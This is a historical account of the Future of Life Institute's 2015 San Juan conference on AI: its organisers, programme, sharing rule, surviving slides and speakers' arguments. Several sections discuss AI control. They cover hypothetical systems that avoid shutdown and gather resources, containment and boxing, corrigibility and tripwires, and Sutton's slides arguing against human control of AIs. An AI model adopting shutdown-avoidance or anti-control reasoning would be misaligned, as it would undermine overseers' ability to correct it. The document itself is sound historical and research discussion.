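# The Future of Life Institute's 2015 Puerto Rico conference on AI: videos, slides and other records

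## The meeting in San Juan and its rules on sharing

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) held a closed meeting on artificial intelligence (AI), "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. It was the first conference held by FLI, a non-profit then less than a year old. About 80 people came, according to *2015*, FLI's review of the year (Conn, 2015). They included AI researchers from universities and companies, economists, lawyers, philosophers and staff of the few organisations that then studied the dangers of very capable AI. No journalists attended, and nobody was to share a talk or a remark without the speaker's permission. As a result, outsiders know very little about the discussions, although they know the programme and guest list well.

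### The worry and its vocabulary

A system can do exactly what its instructions specify and still do the wrong thing, and much of the concern about advanced AI starts from this ordinary engineering problem. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can also empty its own container, it will repeatedly dump the dirt and clean it up again. Some researchers argued that the same kind of mistake could be catastrophic in a system much more capable than its designers, since gathering resources and preventing a shutdown would help with almost any goal. The charity evaluator GiveWell stressed in *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) that this argument does not require the machine to misunderstand people or to hate them.

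How seriously to take this depends partly on how capable AI might become, and how fast. "Human-level AI" means AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people can do. The phrase is imprecise. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, avoided it in their 2012 and 2013 survey of experts because they expected it to put some respondents off. They asked instead about a machine that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". One expert still objected that they could not say what a typical human was.

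"Superintelligence" means AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual field. An "intelligence explosion" is a hypothetical rapid rise in AI ability that begins when AI systems can improve their own design. People build a machine about as able as themselves, it builds a better one, and the process repeats. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965. Human-level AI could also lead to superintelligence slowly, over decades, without an intelligence explosion.

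The survey gives some idea of what experts thought shortly before the meeting. The median respondent put even odds on human-level machines (in Müller and Bostrom's sense) by 2040. If such machines existed, the median respondent expected a 10% chance of superintelligence within two years and a 75% chance within thirty. Researchers from a list of the 100 most-cited AI authors were more doubtful, at 5% and 50%. On average, they gave a 21% chance that the long-run effect on humanity would be bad or extremely bad, compared with 36% among people who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence, which aims directly at human-level systems. Only 170 of 549 people replied, and only 29 of those were on the most-cited list, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. The gap between established AI researchers and people already drawn to the subject is more interesting, because FLI invited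 both groups.

### FLI and the other organisers

FLI had launched publicly on 24 May 2014 with a panel discussion at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), moderated by the actor Alan Alda. In *FLI launch event @ MIT*, Tegmark (2014) introduces the panellists, including Andrew McAfee and Jaan Tallinn, who both later spoke in San Juan. FLI's five founders were the physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre; Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype; Viktoriya Krakovna, a doctoral student in statistics at Harvard; and Meia Chita-Tegmark, who did research in developmental psychology. It had almost no professional staff. Volunteers ran it at first, and Krakovna coordinated them (Future of Life Institute, *About us*).

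All the founders of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) except Tallinn were local organisers of the meeting, along with János Kramár, Richard Mallah and Susan Young. According to FLI's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the money and organisational support came from Tallinn, FLI and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, England, which Tallinn had also co-founded.

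The scientific organising committee was much more eminent than its host, FLI, which had not picked the members for their alarm about AI. The eleven members included all three founders of the AI company DeepMind (Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman), Google's director of research Peter Norvig, and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, who wrote the field's standard textbook with Norvig. Two others, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Bart Selman of Cornell University, had chaired a panel on long-term AI futures in 2008 and 2009 for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society. That panel had reported "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion", while asking for more research on it. The remaining members were Tegmark, the MIT economist Erik Brynjolfsson, Francesca Rossi of the University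 of Padova and Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London.

FLI's stated goal was to identify research that could "maximize the future benefits of AI while avoiding pitfalls". It therefore wanted people who built AI to talk to one another and to experts in economics, law and ethics. Nate Soares was a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small non-profit in Berkeley that works on the mathematics of keeping AI in line with human interests. In MIRI's *An Astounding Year* (2015), he wrote that the meeting was to bring together leading academics, industry research groups and the organisations that studied long-term AI risk. FLI's description does not mention that last group, but the guest list included them.

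### The programme

Guests arrived on Friday 2 January for an evening reception, and the talks began the next morning. There were 17 speakers. A typical session lasted three hours, with a few 20-minute talks and then a panel, whose members made short opening remarks before a general discussion. For early afternoon on Saturday and Sunday, the programme lists "free play" and breakout sessions on the beach. The breakout groups reported back after coffee.

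Saturday morning's talks gave an overview of the meeting's four themes, with one talk on each. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington who studied robotics and drones, spoke on AI and the law. Brynjolfsson spoke on AI and economics. Richard Sutton of the University of Alberta, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a system by reward and trial and error), discussed how and when people might create human-level AI. Russell spoke last, on the long-term future of intelligence, artificial or otherwise.

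The late-afternoon session on the economy covered how to collect the wealth that AI might produce while limiting harm to workers. The speakers were McAfee, who had written *The Second Machine Age* with Brynjolfsson; James Manyika, a director of the consultancy McKinsey's research arm; and Michael Osborne, an Oxford machine-learning researcher who had co-written a 2013 report on which jobs computers could take over. Brynjolfsson returned for the panel, which also included the Toronto business professor Ajay Agrawal, the economist Robin Hanson of George Mason University, and Scott Phoenix, co-founder of the AI start-up Vicarious.

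Sunday morning's session covered whether human-level AI would come, when, and by what route. Engineers might design it directly or reach it through whole brain emulation, which means copying the workings of a human brain into software. The organisers held back questions about what would happen next, and about machines' goals and ethics, until the afternoon. The three speakers were Hassabis, who led general AI work at Google, which had bought DeepMind a year earlier; Dileep George of Vicarious, previously chief technology officer of Numenta, a company that built AI on models of the brain; and Tom Mitchell, the founding chair of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. Sutton and Rossi sat on the panel with Joscha Bach, who worked on cognitive architectures, and Mallah, who headed AI research at the software firm Cambridge Semantics.

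The afternoon session had the title "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" It covered the likely outcomes if an explosion happened and what people could do beforehand to improve them. The programme also raised the "containment problem", which is how to keep a dangerous system shut inside an environment where it can do little damage, and "friendly AI", AI that would go on acting in people's interests however capable it became. Four people spoke:

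- Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* had come out in 2014
- Selman, of Cornell
- Tallinn
- Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX and Tesla Motors

Selman was the only professional AI researcher of the four, a big change from the morning. The panel partly restored the balance with Legg, who had written his doctorate on theoretical models of superintelligent machines, and Shanahan, who had just finished a book called *The Technological Singularity*. The panel also included Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI and Vernor Vinge, a retired computer scientist and science-fiction writer who had argued in a 1993 essay that superhuman AI would end the human era.

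Monday morning's session covered law and ethics, including military and financial systems and criminal uses of AI. According to the programme, if self-driving cars halved the 32,000 annual road deaths in the United States, their makers would get 16,000 lawsuits rather than 16,000 thank-you notes. Russell and colleagues repeated the joke in their paper, but with 20,000 lawsuits. The speakers were Joshua Greene, a Harvard psychologist who studied moral judgement; Heather Roff Perkins of the University of Denver, who worked on the ethics of autonomous weapons; and David Vladeck of Georgetown University, who had run consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission. Calo joined the panel with Thomas Dietterich, the president of AAAI, and Kent Walker, Google's general counsel. The participants left after lunch.

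### Company researchers and the safety community

FLI's caption to the group photograph names 79 people. At least ten of them worked for Google, counting DeepMind. They included DeepMind's three founders, Laurent Orseau, who had joined DeepMind as a research scientist in September 2014, and Ilya Sutskever, a Google research scientist who specialised in neural networks. Others from Google worked in policy, communications and law. Phoenix and George came from Vicarious.

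At least a dozen people in the photograph belonged to three organisations with an interest in long-term risk. Yudkowsky, Soares, Katja Grace and the executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, came from MIRI. Bostrom, who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, attended with colleagues including Stuart Armstrong, Daniel Dewey and Anders Sandberg. Tallinn, co-founder Huw Price and executive director Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh came from CSER. Several younger researchers with related interests, including Paul Christiano, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, and Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student at Stanford, had no post at any of the three.

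These groups were tiny compared with the field they hoped to influence. Soares estimated that fewer than five people in the world worked full-time on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people actually want, in mid-2014. He and his colleagues at MIRI wrote a series of papers setting out their technical agenda in time for the meeting. GiveWell had been trying to find out why mainstream computer scientists paid so little attention to the arguments, but it paused its inquiry when it heard about the conference and sent someone to attend.

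The guest list is an imperfect record of who attended. The Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015), a booklet of participants' biographies, has entries for the neuroscientist Christof Koch and the PayPal co-founder Luke Nosek, who are not in the photograph. The writer Sam Harris is in the photograph but has no biography, which puzzled a commenter on *Slides online from The Future of AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Norvig and Horvitz appear in neither the booklet nor the photograph, so their membership of the organising committee doesn't show that they travelled to San Juan.

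### The rule on sharing

Many closed meetings use the Chatham House Rule, named after a policy institute in London. Under the rule, participants may freely use the information they receive, but may not reveal the identity or affiliation of the speaker or any other participant. For example, if a researcher predicts human-level AI within twenty years, an economist in the audience can publish the prediction as long as nothing in the article identifies the researcher.

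FLI invoked "Chatham House Rules" but added its own condition that "nobody's talks or statements will be shared without their permission". This is much stricter than the Chatham House Rule about content. The economist could not publish the prediction, even without naming the researcher, until the researcher agreed. FLI was more relaxed about identity, since it published the names of the speakers, the panellists and most of the guests. Chatham House suggests going "off the record" when its Rule is not strict enough, and FLI's arrangement was close to that, except that any speaker could choose to release their own words.

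FLI's stated reason was "to facilitate candid and constructive discussions". It did not elaborate, but the secrecy probably appealed to people who worked at rival companies or whose colleagues regarded superintelligence as science fiction. According to the LessWrong post, the meeting itself also stayed secret until it was over. FLI published a short notice, Galef (2015), in *AI Conference*, on 11 January. By then, most of the speakers had agreed to post their talks.

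FLI's rule made panel discussions harder to release than talks. A talk needed only its speaker's permission, but releasing a whole panel discussion would have required the agreement of all four or five panelists and every audience member who joined in.

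## Which videos exist and how the talks circulated

No public recording of any talk or panel in San Juan has come to light. The speakers released slides instead. The Future of Life Institute's programme page links to a PDF for 13 of the 17 talks, but has no links to videos. The page is dated 12 October 2015, nine months after the conference, so FLI had time to add any video it meant to publish.

Somebody may still have filmed the sessions. FLI could have kept recordings for its own use, or hoped to publish them but failed to get the speakers' permission. Its notices from January 2015 don't mention filming. The programmes of its later conferences are better evidence that it published no recordings, because they have "video" links next to many talks, while the San Juan programme has only "pdf" links.

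### Slides from 13 speakers

The four speakers without slides are Calo, Hassabis, Musk and Vladeck, so some subjects are much better covered than others. The economics slides are complete, with Brynjolfsson's overview and the talks by McAfee, Manyika and Osborne. Law has almost no coverage, because Calo and Vladeck were the only law professors who gave talks. The only slides from the Monday session are those of Greene, a psychologist, and Roff Perkins, an ethicist. The session on creating human-level AI is missing the slides of Hassabis, who was also the only speaker from Google. The session on the intelligence explosion has slides from everyone except Musk.

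FLI doesn't say why it has no slides from these four speakers. They may have refused permission, or they may have spoken without slides. Records of FLI's next big conference, held at Asilomar in California in January 2017, offer some support for the second explanation. Calo and Hassabis both spoke there and let FLI publish films of their talks. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) includes those films but no slides for either of them, while most of the other speakers in their two sessions have both a film and a PDF. This suggests that Calo and Hassabis were willing to share their talks in 2017 and perhaps had no slides in either year. They may also have been more cautious in 2015, when the subject was less respectable.

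Even a complete set of slides would record only a small part of the meeting. At 20 minutes a talk, the 13 PDFs cover a little over four of the fifteen hours in the five main sessions. The Saturday morning talks probably ran longer, since only four of them filled a three-hour session. Most of the remaining time went to panels and general discussion, which slides can't capture. The slides also don't show what speakers added, skipped or took back while talking.

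### How the slides spread

FLI's wording may have helped create the impression that the talks were filmed. On 11 January, six days after the guests left, Galef wrote, "Most of the speakers have posted their talks." Three weeks later, she wrote "many" instead of "most" in *January 2015 Newsletter* (Galef, 2015), which directed readers to FLI's website for the talks. Both words fit 13 out of 17. "Talks" meant slide files, but a reader who didn't follow the link could reasonably have expected recordings.

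The newsletter gave the conference little prominence. It began with FLI's open letter on AI research, published that month, and then reported a gift from Musk. Galef listed more than a dozen outlets that had covered the letter, including the BBC, *Wired* and the *Financial Times*, and several more that had covered the gift. The newsletter had no such list for the slides, which seem to have circulated mainly among people who already followed the subject.

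Some of those people read LessWrong, a forum where users had discussed the dangers of advanced AI for years. One user announced there that the slides were available but did not describe their contents. The user was more excited by the guest list, which included both people familiar to the forum and famous names such as Musk, Sam Harris and the three founders of DeepMind. The user took the turnout as a sign that worries about AI were "going mainstream". One reader asked for highlights and conclusions, but participants could share little because FLI's rule allowed them to repeat only their own remarks.

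The comment about Harris's missing biography appeared under the same post. The Future of Life Institute's booklet does leave him out, but the caption to the group photograph lists him first among the five people seated at the front.

The photograph is better evidence than the booklet, which looks as if it was prepared in advance and could easily have missed a late addition to the guest list. Anthony Aguirre took the picture and, according to the caption, was "photoshopped in", but nothing suggests that Harris was too. Harris almost certainly attended, though the programme doesn't list him as a speaker or panellist.

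### Musk's video about his donation

The press described one video connected with the meeting. On 15 January 2015, ten days after the conference ended, Musk announced that he was giving FLI $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. Business Insider (2015) reported that he did so in a YouTube video and quoted one sentence from it, in which Musk said there should "probably be a much larger amount of money" for AI safety, spent in more than one way.

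Business Insider doesn't give the video's title or length, or say where Musk recorded it. He and FLI's founders had been together in San Juan earlier that month, so they could have filmed it there, but they could equally have filmed it later somewhere else. If they did film it in San Juan, it is the only known film from the meeting. Even so, it would be a funding announcement, not a recording of the talk Musk gave in the session on the intelligence explosion.

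Musk also made two written statements that day that are easy to confuse with what he said in the video. One was a tweet with a pun, "It's all fun & games until someone loses an I". The other appeared in FLI's press announcement, which the robotics site Robohub republished as *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (Siegel, 2015). In it, Musk cited the leading AI researchers who had signed the open letter calling AI safety important, and said that he agreed with them and was "today" committing the money. His sentence in the video is instead about how little anyone was spending.

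The organisers' accounts are less helpful than one would expect, as neither CSER (2015) nor Galef (2015) mentions a video. CSER, which had Musk as an adviser, noted that the announcement followed his participation in San Juan. Galef's *Elon Musk donates $10M to our research program* is a short notice from a week later with a list of press coverage.

A second video of Musk talking about AI appeared that spring. *Gates & Musk discuss AI* (Tegmark, 2015) linked to the video and a transcript of a conversation between Musk and Bill Gates. Gates shared Musk's concerns about safety and called FLI's new research programme "absolutely fantastic". The conversation must have taken place after the San Juan meeting, because they were discussing a programme that Musk's gift had paid for.

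### The 2017 films from Asilomar

The film most easily mistaken for a San Juan session is a panel from the 2017 Asilomar conference. The Sunday afternoon session in 2015 was titled "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", and FLI called the corresponding Asilomar session "Superintelligence: Science or fiction?" Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Musk, the four people who gave talks in the first session, all sat on the main panel in the second. The organisers asked nearly the same questions both times, about the likely outcomes and what people could do in advance to improve them.

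Sam Harris' *Superintelligence* (2017) identifies the film as a discussion at Asilomar, moderated by Tegmark. The other five panellists were Harris, Russell, Hassabis, the philosopher David Chalmers and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who worked at Google. Neither Chalmers nor Kurzweil appears in the San Juan programme, booklet or photograph, so their presence is a quick way to tell the meetings apart.

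Viewers could make the same mistake with other Asilomar films. FLI gave the opening session the subtitle "Progress since Puerto Rico 2015", and the speakers included Brynjolfsson, Russell and Calo, three of the four people who had given the overview talks in San Juan. Hassabis spoke in a session on creating human-level AI in both years. His 2015 talk is undocumented, and the filmed one took place two years later, so it can't establish what he said in San Juan.

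FLI published the 2017 films under a condition much like the one it had set in 2015. Conn explains that it posted videos and slides only with the speaker's approval, to honour the organisers' "FrieNDA", a friendly version of a non-disclosure agreement. Almost all the speakers approved. All eight panels at the main conference have a video, including one with eight panellists and another with nine. The few gaps include the talks by Legg and Roff Perkins, which have neither a film nor slides. Conn (2017) gave the films their own page, *BAI Videos*, that February.

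The sharing rule alone seems less likely to explain the lack of San Juan films. Getting permission from a whole panel is awkward, but FLI did it eight times in 2017, and most of the San Juan speakers had been willing to release their slides within days. FLI probably didn't film the 2015 sessions, or at least never planned to publish the films. It had few staff then, and it had promised its guests a private meeting. Slides and films aren't fully comparable, though, because people may agree to publish slides they have checked and still not want the public to watch them argue.

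### The return to Puerto Rico in 2019

Searching for films of FLI's "Puerto Rico conference" also turns up videos of a different meeting, on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which FLI held on the island in January 2019. Many of its talks and panels are on video, again with the speakers' approval (Gronlund, 2019, *Beneficial AGI 2019*). Six of the 17 speakers from the 2015 San Juan conference appear in them. Russell gave a talk called "Provably beneficial AI", Bostrom, Selman, Greene and Manyika joined panels, and Brynjolfsson moderated Manyika's panel.

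The descriptions attached to these films add to the confusion. The cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum moderated one panel, on possible routes to AGI, with Bostrom and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Irina Higgins and Yi Zeng. When the Lifeboat Foundation, a non-profit, reposted the video as *Possible Paths to Artificial General Intelligence*, it included FLI's standard text about the conference, which begins "After our Puerto Rico AI conference in 2015". Anyone searching for those words would find an FLI film that features a San Juan speaker but was recorded at a different meeting.

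The 2019 programme states that there are no videos from the two-day technical workshop before the main conference. A similar note about San Juan would have settled which videos exist from 2015, but FLI never published one.

### Russell's Cambridge lecture

Russell's San Juan talk, "The long-term future of (artificial) intelligence", had the same title as a public lecture he gave later in 2015 in Cambridge, England, so even the title does not show which of the two a video records. CSER hosted the Cambridge lecture, and Krakovna (2015) drew attention to it on FLI's website on 1 June in *Stuart Russell on the long-term future of AI*. CSER separately announced that the lecture was online, along with one on human extinction by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, and that both would soon be on its YouTube channel.

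According to Krakovna's summary, Russell discusses in the film how to contain a powerful AI system and how to give it goals that match human values, and he answers common misconceptions about the risks. His abstract mentions the "dire warnings" from Stephen Hawking, Musk and Gates that had filled the news in recent months. Russell argued that the field needed "a fundamental reorientation", though some AI researchers dismissed these concerns.

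Russell may well have reused material from San Juan in his Cambridge lecture, but there he was speaking to the general public. His San Juan slides are available, so viewers can check which parts of the lecture match them.

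## What the speakers' slides say about AI and its risks

In *Creating Human-level AI*, Richard Sutton made the clearest forecast in the surviving slides. He put the chance of human-level AI at 25% by 2030 and 50% by 2040, with a 10% chance that it would never come. He called this an educated guess and showed no calculation behind the dates. His reason for expecting human-level AI at all was that people are biological machines, so scientists will eventually work out how they function and then improve on the design with materials and methods that evolution never had. He also argued that the work would be too valuable, and the developers too numerous, for anyone to forbid it.

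His even odds by 2040 match the median in Müller and Bostrom's expert survey, which Bostrom showed the next day in *The Road Ahead*. The survey's other medians were a 10% chance by 2022 and a 90% chance by 2075. In *Working towards human-level intelligence*, Dileep George made a more limited forecast, of when the fundamental research problems would be solved. He ruled this out within five years, saw a "small possibility" within ten and gave better than even odds within twenty (by 2035).

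In *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*, Stuart Russell gave no date for superintelligence. He wrote that few AI researchers thought it was imminent, but that breakthroughs are notoriously hard to predict. On 11 September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed power from atoms as "moonshine", and the next day Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction. This example shows that an eminent expert can be badly wrong, but not how often that happens. Russell's argument required only a real chance of superintelligence in the medium term. If there is one, he argued, people should start work now, because professional standards and global regulation take a long time. He imagined aliens emailing humanity to say that they would arrive in 30 to 50 years, and getting an out-of-office reply.

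### Computation or design

Sutton distinguished two ways to build AI. In "design", researchers use their intuitions about how intelligence works to engineer something similar. In "meta-design", they supply only general principles and algorithms, and let computation and data determine the rest. He thought that design had always been more appealing in the short run and meta-design more successful in the long run. His evidence was four problems where researchers had expected human ideas to be the key:

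- Chess fell to large-scale search in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion.
- Go programs improved rapidly from about 2006, once they chose moves by sampling many possible continuations of the game.
- Statistical learning from large bodies of text overtook hand-written language rules from about 1988.
- Deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, took over object recognition from 2012.

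Temporal-difference learning, one of Sutton's inventions, is a good example of a general method. A system predicts how much reward it will eventually get, takes a step, and predicts again with slightly more information. It then moves the old prediction towards the new one. In this way it "learns a guess from a guess" and doesn't need a person to supply the right answer. Sutton's plan was to give robots such methods and have them learn about the world entirely by predicting and controlling what they sensed.

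Bart Selman's slides support Sutton on computation. In *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman writes that the core ideas of deep learning dated from the mid-1980s but needed several orders of magnitude more computing power and data to work well. By then, many researchers had moved on to other methods, and the field did not expect the advance.

George had a much lower opinion of reinforcement learning. He classed both it and the usual way of training neural networks as "old-brain" methods, which learn responses from huge numbers of examples without modelling the world. He compared the result to a look-up table with little ability to imagine or plan. He wanted to borrow assumptions from the neocortex, the part of the brain that expanded in mammals. He thought the neocortex was general enough to handle both sight and hearing, but specialised enough to learn quickly. Its specialisation makes it bad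 at reading QR codes, for instance. His company, Vicarious, had solved CAPTCHAs, the distorted text that websites use to keep out bots, with fewer than 1,000 training examples. This was impressive, but the task was narrow, and George still listed language and concept learning as open questions.

Tom Mitchell wanted to raise a computer more like a child, over years and with some human guidance. His main example in *Raising a Computer* is NELL, a program that had been reading the web around the clock since January 2010 and had collected 90 million "candidate beliefs". It also learned rules for inferring facts it hadn't read, such as the rule that an athlete who plays for a hockey team probably plays hockey. Mitchell acknowledged that NELL lacked, among other things, a deep understanding of single sentences, a grasp of time, and goals. He gave no date for human-level AI and didn't mention risk,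 but the organisers had reserved questions about goals and ethics for the afternoon, so we can't infer much about his views from these omissions.

Mitchell and Selman both used sentences that were easy for people to understand but hard for machines at the time. In Selman's, a large ball crashes through a table "because it was made of Styrofoam", and readers need to know that Styrofoam is weak to understand that "it" means the table. Language models now handle such sentences routinely, and their development was much closer to Sutton's meta-design than to George's neocortex-based approach.

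### Controlling AI or sharing power with it

Sutton ended his talk with "the hard problem", which he saw as sharing power. He defined a slave as someone who works for another against their will and would stop if not coerced. He argued that slavery is wrong and makes enemies, so people who build superintelligent slaves will have superintelligent adversaries. He wrote, "Nevertheless, many here are trying to make slavery work".

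Sutton instead proposed accepting that humans would not control all AIs. AIs and people would compete and cooperate much as people do with one another, though the differences between AIs and people would be greater. He said society should prepare legal, political and cultural arrangements to make this go well. Conventional humans would inevitably become less important, and he advised them to lose their "sense of entitlement" and include AIs in their "circle of empathy".

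Russell, who spoke next, worried about the robot vacuum cleaner's problem arising in a far more capable machine, which would be extremely good at achieving something other than what people really want. An Internet connection would give it enough influence, even without robots. He added that if designers leave out part of what people value, the machine's best plan often pushes that part to an extreme. For instance, a system that managed a city's traffic purely for speed would have no reason to limit noise or injuries.

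Russell's answer was "provably beneficial" AI. One approach was inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers what people want by watching what they do. If the machine also stays uncertain about its inference and avoids risks, it should act cautiously. Russell conceded that people are irrational and inconsistent, and that their values differ. But he said there is a vast amount of evidence about human behaviour and what people think of it, and that even much less capable machines will need to understand human values to work in people's homes.

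Neither man's reply to the other survives, but each could have made a good one. Russell could have said that his plan doesn't meet Sutton's definition of slavery. A machine that wanted what people want would not be working against its will, so nobody would have to coerce it. The accusation is a much stronger objection to "boxing", or sealing an AI off from the world, which Russell noted nobody could do completely. He could also have asked why a far more powerful AI would keep its side of a bargain with humans. People keep agreements partly because they are roughly equal in strength. Without that equality, the AI would need good values to keep it to the bargain, and those are what Russell was trying to secure.

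Sutton's best reply is that control would have to succeed everywhere, and he expected there to be too many independent developers for that. Russell himself asked whether anyone could guarantee the properties of systems that think further ahead than people and can modify themselves. If some attempts failed, people would have to live with AIs they didn't control, and they would be better off if they already had institutions for doing so. That is a good reason to prepare those institutions but a weak reason to give up on alignment, because the institutions would work much better with AIs that cared about people.

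Bostrom distinguished a "singleton", in which one decision-maker dominates the world, from a "multipolar" outcome with several powers. He thought things could "easily go wrong" in either case, so Sutton's expectation of many competing AIs would not have reassured him. His "Common Good Principle" called for superintelligence to serve "all of humanity" and widely shared ethical ideals, and didn't explicitly mention the AIs' own interests. But he also listed "mind crime" among the problems, his book's term for the mistreatment of conscious minds inside a computer. So he and Sutton were both concerned about how people might treat AIs, though they disagreed about who should be in charge.

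The PDFs don't show how this dispute went in the room. Sutton may have made the slavery remark as a joke, built the talk around it or softened it aloud. A passing comment can take up as much space on a slide as a central argument. The slides also don't identify the "many here" he had in mind. Russell may have responded directly, or audience members may have objected. Sutton also joined the panel on Sunday morning, where he could have changed his position, and Yudkowsky and Legg could have commented that afternoon.

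### What researchers could do about the risk

Selman reported that many AI researchers had found outsiders' warnings alarmist at the time of the AAAI panel he and Horvitz had chaired, but that by 2015 "a good fraction" of researchers had become more concerned. His main explanation was that machines were finally starting to see and hear. Researchers had spent decades developing planning and reasoning methods that assumed perceptual information would be available, and they could now connect those methods to the real world.

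They still had no consensus on what to do. Russell cited the 1975 Asilomar meeting, where biologists agreed to restrict experiments with recombinant DNA, as proof that scientists can control research. Selman thought AI was a harder case because the DNA experiments posed immediate dangers and could be physically contained in laboratories, whereas AI techniques such as face recognition were already in use. He preferred to build safeguards into AI systems, such as provable limits on their behaviour or separate AI modules that monitor a running system. Russell wasn't proposing to stop AI research either, so they disagreed more about the Asilomar precedent than about policy.

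Bostrom was more concerned with building a profession. He wanted theoretical progress on the control problem, trust between AI developers and the safety community, and safety experts whom companies could hire and would want to hire. Only a handful of people then worked on AI safety, but he listed more than two dozen lines of research, including "corrigibility" (making a system accept correction) and "tripwires" that would detect dangerous behaviour.

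Tallinn's short essay *People Must Take Responsibility For Their Actions* (2015) was written for the website Edge and is not a record of his San Juan talk. In it he described LA-602, a report in which Manhattan Project scientists examined whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere and destroy the Earth. He called the report the first piece of existential risk research, and in his title he extended the same responsibility to today's technologists.

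### How fast an intelligence explosion could be

Bostrom distinguished the time until AI reaches human level from the "takeoff", the time it then takes to become strongly superintelligent. A fast takeoff would last minutes, hours or days, an intermediate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Even if human-level AI is a long way off, people could therefore have almost no time to react once it arrives. Bostrom thought the takeoff "might be rather fast", but his slides give no probability for this.

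George argued that a shortage of data would prevent uncontrolled growth. He cited the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. If a machine observes data $Y$ about the world $X$ and computes $Z$ from $Y$ alone, then

$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y),$$

where $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. In other words, going over the same data repeatedly can't add information about the world. George imagined a superhuman AI that knew nothing about gravity or the Earth's orbit, and asked how long it would take to discover that a year has 365 days.

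The theorem is correct, but it does not limit AI as much as George suggested. People extract only a small part of the information in their data, and a better thinker could extract more. For example, a careful observer could estimate the length of the year from a few weeks of the sun's drift against the stars. Mathematics and programming, which matter a lot for improving AI, need few new observations of the physical world. George's argument is stronger for biology or engineering, where experiments take time.

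### Wealth and jobs

The economists were more worried about who would benefit. Brynjolfsson (2015), in *AI and Economics*, argued that digital progress makes the economy bigger but no economic law guarantees that most people will gain. He expected highly skilled workers to gain at the expense of others, owners of capital at the expense of labour, and "superstars" at the expense of everyone else. He left open whether machines that did mental work would complement human workers, as the Industrial Revolution's machines mostly had, or replace them. Six weeks later, he and Andrew McAfee presented similar material in Washington at a forum of the Hamilton Project, an economic policy group. In their slides, *The Future of Work in the Machine Age*, Brynjolfsson and McAfee (2015) listed abilities that had seemed uniquely human in 2005, such as complex communication, alongside machines' progress in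 the same areas. These slides indicate McAfee's views that winter, but they don't record what he told the audience in San Juan.

In *Can technology and productivity save the day?*, James Manyika worried that productivity would grow too slowly. Over the previous 50 years, output in 20 large economies had grown by 3.6% a year, about half of it from a growing workforce. Manyika calculated that growth would fall to 2.1% over the next 50 years if productivity kept rising at its old rate, because the workforce would almost stop growing. Automating knowledge work could help, and McKinsey put its potential value at $5.2 trillion to $6.7 trillion a year by 2025. That estimate cannot be checked against GDP because it includes benefits to consumers that GDP leaves out, and McKinsey did not adjust it for the chance that firms would fail to adopt the technology. Manyika also showed how few workers the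 new industries needed. Detroit's three biggest companies had 1.2 million employees in 1990, while Silicon Valley's three biggest had 137,000 in 2014 and almost the same revenue.

Michael Osborne's slides, written with Carl Benedikt Frey, explain how they estimated which jobs computers could do. They labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not, then trained a program to rate all 702 in their data by the skills required. The ratings sometimes contradicted their labels. They had labelled waiters as not automatable, but the program gave waiters a 0.94 probability of being automatable. *The Future of Employment* (2013), the paper behind the talk, is best known for its estimate that about 47% of US jobs were at risk. That figure describes what machines could do, not how many people will lose their jobs. Frey and Osborne also predicted that creative and highly skilled work would be relatively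 safe. This looks doubtful now that AI can write software and produce illustrations but still can't do a waiter's job.

### Moral judgement and weapons

Joshua Greene's slides show why it would be difficult to program a machine with human morality. Greene set out rules like those of Isaac Asimov's fictional robots, which forbid a robot to harm a person or to allow harm through inaction. But people's judgements about harm depend on details that are hard to defend. In one comparison, 68% thought they had to help a person in need nearby, but only 34% thought so if the person was far away. Only 31% approved of pushing one man to his death to save five others, while 63% approved if they could use a switch. A machine that learned values by watching people, as Russell proposed, would have to either copy or correct such inconsistencies.

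Heather Roff Perkins dealt with a more immediate problem in *Law, Ethics, & Autonomous Weapons Systems*. She planned to cover just war theory, the laws of war, United Nations talks on "killer robots" and American policy. Her agenda also included the question of whether the subject was "autonomous" weapons or AI. The distinction is useful because a weapon can select targets by simple rules without being intelligent. Selman thought AI researchers could agree on a ban on developing autonomous lethal drones, but would find it much harder to restrict the underlying technologies.

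### How the forecasts have turned out

Sutton's most testable forecast, that a computer would be world champion at Go in 2025, was much too late. He had extrapolated from the steady improvement of Go programs since 2005. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016, and the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in 2017. *Interactions between the AI Control Problem and the Governance Problem* (Bostrom, 2017) quotes Lee's prediction that he would win "by a near landslide" and his later admission that he was "in shock".

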